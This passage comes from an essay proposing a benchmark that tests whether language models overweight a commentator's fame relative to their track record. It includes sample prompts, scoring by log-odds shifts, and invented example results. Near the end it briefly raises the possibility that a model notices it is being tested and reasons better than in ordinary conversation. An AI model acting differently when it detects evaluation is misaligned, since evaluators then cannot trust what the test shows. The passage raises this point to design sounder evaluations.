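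ForecastBench avoids leaks by asking only about the future, so researchers have to wait for the results. A replayable environment lets them use past events instead. It is a fixed archive of dated articles that lets a model forecast as if from a chosen past day. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Forecast-Dojo* from 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles.

Each model forecast each event on several dates, and its search tool found only articles dated on or before the forecast date. Ye and colleagues left out the last two days before each market closed, when reports may already reveal the result. They also had a language model check the evidence for leaks and dropped the events that failed this check. The 230 test events began and ended between March and May 2026, after the stated knowledge cutoff or release date of all 12 models they tested.

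The results suggest that these precautions mostly worked. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Without search, the models averaged about that score throughout an event, which would be surprising if they remembered the outcomes. With search, their average improved from 0.670 early in an event to 0.606 late in it, with the largest gains when a lot of new evidence had appeared. The best model scored 0.546, worse than the market's 0.498.

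These events will be less useful for testing future models, whose training data will probably cover them. Forecast-Dojo also doesn't measure how much weight a model gives each author it reads. Even if it did, nobody knows how much weight most of those authors deserve.

### A proposed test with invented commentators

The test proposed here, which nobody has yet run, avoids both problems by inventing the commentators and the events. There is no outcome to leak, and the designer can calculate how far each prediction should move the model. A typical prompt would read:

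> Recessions begin in 20% of years in Tavoria. Marta Ellingrove's television programme has two million viewers. Every November for 20 years, she has forecast whether a recession would begin the next year in each of 40 countries. She predicted 128 of the 160 recessions that began, and also predicted a recession in 384 of the 640 cases where none began. Neither her wording nor the methods she describes have affected her accuracy. This month she wrote, "A recession will certainly begin in Tavoria next year," and gave no reasons. What is the probability that a recession begins in Tavoria next year?

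The designer varies four features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Fame | Television programme with two million viewers, or newsletter with 300 subscribers |
| Record | Strong (64 false alarms in 640 cases), weak (384 false alarms), or none ("nobody has scored her forecasts") |
| Wording | "Will certainly begin" or "will probably begin" |
| Method | Describes a statistical model with 12 indicators, or gives no reasons |

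Crossing these factors gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells. Both records have the same 128 hits. They match the records of the habitual pessimist and the selective forecaster described earlier, whose warnings have likelihood ratios of 1.33 and 8. The records are long enough that luck hardly matters. In the cells without a record, the designer removes the sentence about her past accuracy.

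The prompt gives hits and false alarms separately because a single accuracy figure would not distinguish them. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler set-up where a report is truthful with probability *q* whatever the facts are. Such a report can change the log-odds by at most log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 1.39 for a reporter who is right 80% of the time. When Ellingrove has a strong record, she also predicts 80% of recessions, but she rarely gives false alarms, so her warning should raise the log-odds by more than 1.39.

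The test should use about 200 questions that vary in country, event and base rate. Each commentator's name should appear equally often in every cell, in case a model associates some names with expertise. The designer should also check that no real pundit has any of these names.

The prompts should also vary the format of the record, since a model might otherwise pass or fail because of the layout. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol gave a summary of coin tosses only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the same tosses written out one by one. Half the prompts could therefore give Ellingrove's totals, and the other half could give a table of her results by year.

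Each question also needs a version with no commentator, to establish the model's baseline answer. In another version, the commentator writes about the economy but makes no prediction, which shows whether the extra text alone changes the model's answer.

### Scoring the shifts

The main measurement is the change in log-odds:

shift = log-odds of the answer with the prediction − log-odds of the answer without it

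Measuring each shift from the model's own earlier answer makes models with different starting points comparable. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures belief revision this way. Guo and colleagues also varied a predictor's stated accuracy and compared the resulting shifts in log-odds with Bayes' rule. An answer of 0% or 100% would make the shift infinite, so the scorer should count those answers as 1% and 99%.

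By Bayes' rule, a prediction should shift the log-odds of the model's answer by 0.29 (the natural logarithm of 1.33) if its source has a weak record, and by 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) if its source has a strong one. Once the model has the record, fame, wording and method should make no difference.

Suppose a model shifts its log-odds by 0.9 for a famous source with a weak record and by 0.5 for an unknown source with a strong one. It is deferring more to the less accurate source. If it starts at 20%, it moves to 38% after the famous source's warning, when the right answer is 25%, and to 29% after the unknown source's warning, when the right answer is 67%.

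Those two results don't show how much of the error comes from fame and how much from neglecting the record. The other two combinations are needed for that. The table adds invented results for them:

| Source | Correct shift | Model's shift | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, weak record | 0.29 | 0.9 | 25% | 38% |
| Unknown, weak record | 0.29 | 0.1 | 25% | 22% |
| Famous, strong record | 2.08 | 1.3 | 67% | 48% |
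| Unknown, strong record | 2.08 | 0.5 | 67% | 29% |

The fame effect is the average difference between famous and unknown sources with the same record. Here it is 0.8, which more than doubles the odds, but it should be zero. The record effect is the average difference between strong and weak records at the same level of fame. Here it is 0.4, but it should be 2.08 − 0.29 = 1.79, so the model responds to the record only 22% as much as it should.

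Passing has to depend on both numbers, because a model that ignored every commentator would have a perfect fame effect of zero. The scorer can calculate the effects of wording and method the same way as the fame effect.

A reasonable pass mark would be a record effect between 70% and 130% of the correct value and a fame effect whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. A fame effect of 0.2 would move an answer from 20% to 23%. If the fame effect has a standard deviation of 0.8 across questions, a test with 200 questions would estimate its average to within about 0.11, with 95% confidence. A model with no fame effect would then meet the fame criterion nearly nine times in ten. The test would need 24,000 short answers, five for each of the 4,800 prompts, plus those for the versions without a prediction.

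The commentators should also sometimes predict that no recession will begin. The correct shift is then −0.69 for the commentator with the weak record and −1.50 for the one with the strong record. A model that raises its estimate whenever a text mentions a recession would do badly on these prompts.

To help explain why a model failed, the researcher can show it two commentators' records in a new conversation and ask who is more reliable. A model that picks the right commentator understands the records but doesn't use them when it forecasts. Pradhan and Goley found the same gap with impossible statistics.

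### When fame may deserve some weight

The 8 cells without a record have no single right answer. Fame could be evidence of accuracy if broadcasters tend to hire good forecasters, or if audiences stop following those who are often wrong. Suppose 30% of famous commentators and 10% of unknown ones are selective forecasters, and the rest are habitual pessimists. A famous commentator's warning should then shift the answer by 0.58 and an unknown one's by 0.37, so fame would add about 0.2.

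That advantage disappears once the model sees 800 of the commentator's scored forecasts, because they show which kind of forecaster the commentator is. A model is therefore consistent if it gives fame a little weight when it has no track record to look at and no weight when it has one.

Fame may not deserve even that much weight in the real world, since better-known experts did no better in Tetlock's study. The scorer should therefore report the fame effect in these cells without setting a pass mark. A very large effect would still be a bad sign. If a famous commentator with no track record shifts the answer by 2, the model is treating fame like an excellent track record.

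The designer could give these cells a right answer too by stating in some prompts how common selective forecasters are among famous and unknown commentators. The model would then have to give fame exactly as much weight as the evidence supports.

### Scoring the attribution

A model could get all the probabilities right and still describe the commentators carelessly, so attribution needs its own score. It also needs its own prompts, because the column should contain a condition that hasn't been met yet, and such a condition would change the correct shift. For example, Ellingrove could write on November 3 that a recession will probably begin next year if Tavoria's central bank raises interest rates, and the user could then ask what she expects.

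An answer gets one point each for including Marta Ellingrove's name, the date of her column, the strength of her claim, and its condition, and a fifth for not inventing a track record. "Marta Ellingrove, who has an excellent record, says a recession is coming" earns one point out of five, for the name. If the prompt includes her record, an answer loses the fifth point for changing the numbers but not for leaving the record out.

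The scorer should also report invented records separately, since they can do more harm than a missing date. Comparing how often they occur for famous and unknown commentators would be useful, because a model that makes up good records for famous people has a fame bias that might not show in its probabilities.

A program can check names and dates, but a person or a language model has to judge whether "may" fairly reports "probably". If a language model does this, people should also grade a random sample of the answers.

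### What a pass would leave open

A model that passes might still defer too much to real celebrities, because it may have read thousands of articles about a real pundit, while the prompt conveys fame with a single phrase, "two million viewers." Researchers could put a real name and an invented one on the same column and compare the shifts. But they wouldn't know how big the difference should be, because the model may have learned something true about the real pundit's accuracy.

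The test also puts the record next to the prediction. In a web search, an assistant would have to think to look for the record, find it, and remember it after reading dozens of pages, some of which repeat the same column. Researchers could test whether a model looks for the record by adding invented columns to an archive like Forecast-Dojo's and putting each commentator's record in a separate article.

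A model might also detect that it is being tested, since an invented country and a neat count of false alarms look like an exam question. It may then apply Bayes' rule where it wouldn't in an ordinary conversation. Some prompts should therefore embed the same facts in a realistic article and a casual question. If the fame effect grows as the prompts become more natural, the results from the plain prompts underestimate it.

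Developers could also train on the test, deliberately or not. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) note that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their benchmark results, and that test questions can end up in training data. Using new names, countries and counts in every run would help, but a model could still learn the format. This matters most for a model trained on the set of invented commentators proposed earlier. Its test should use different subjects and a different layout, such as doctors' predictions about patients in a long email exchange.
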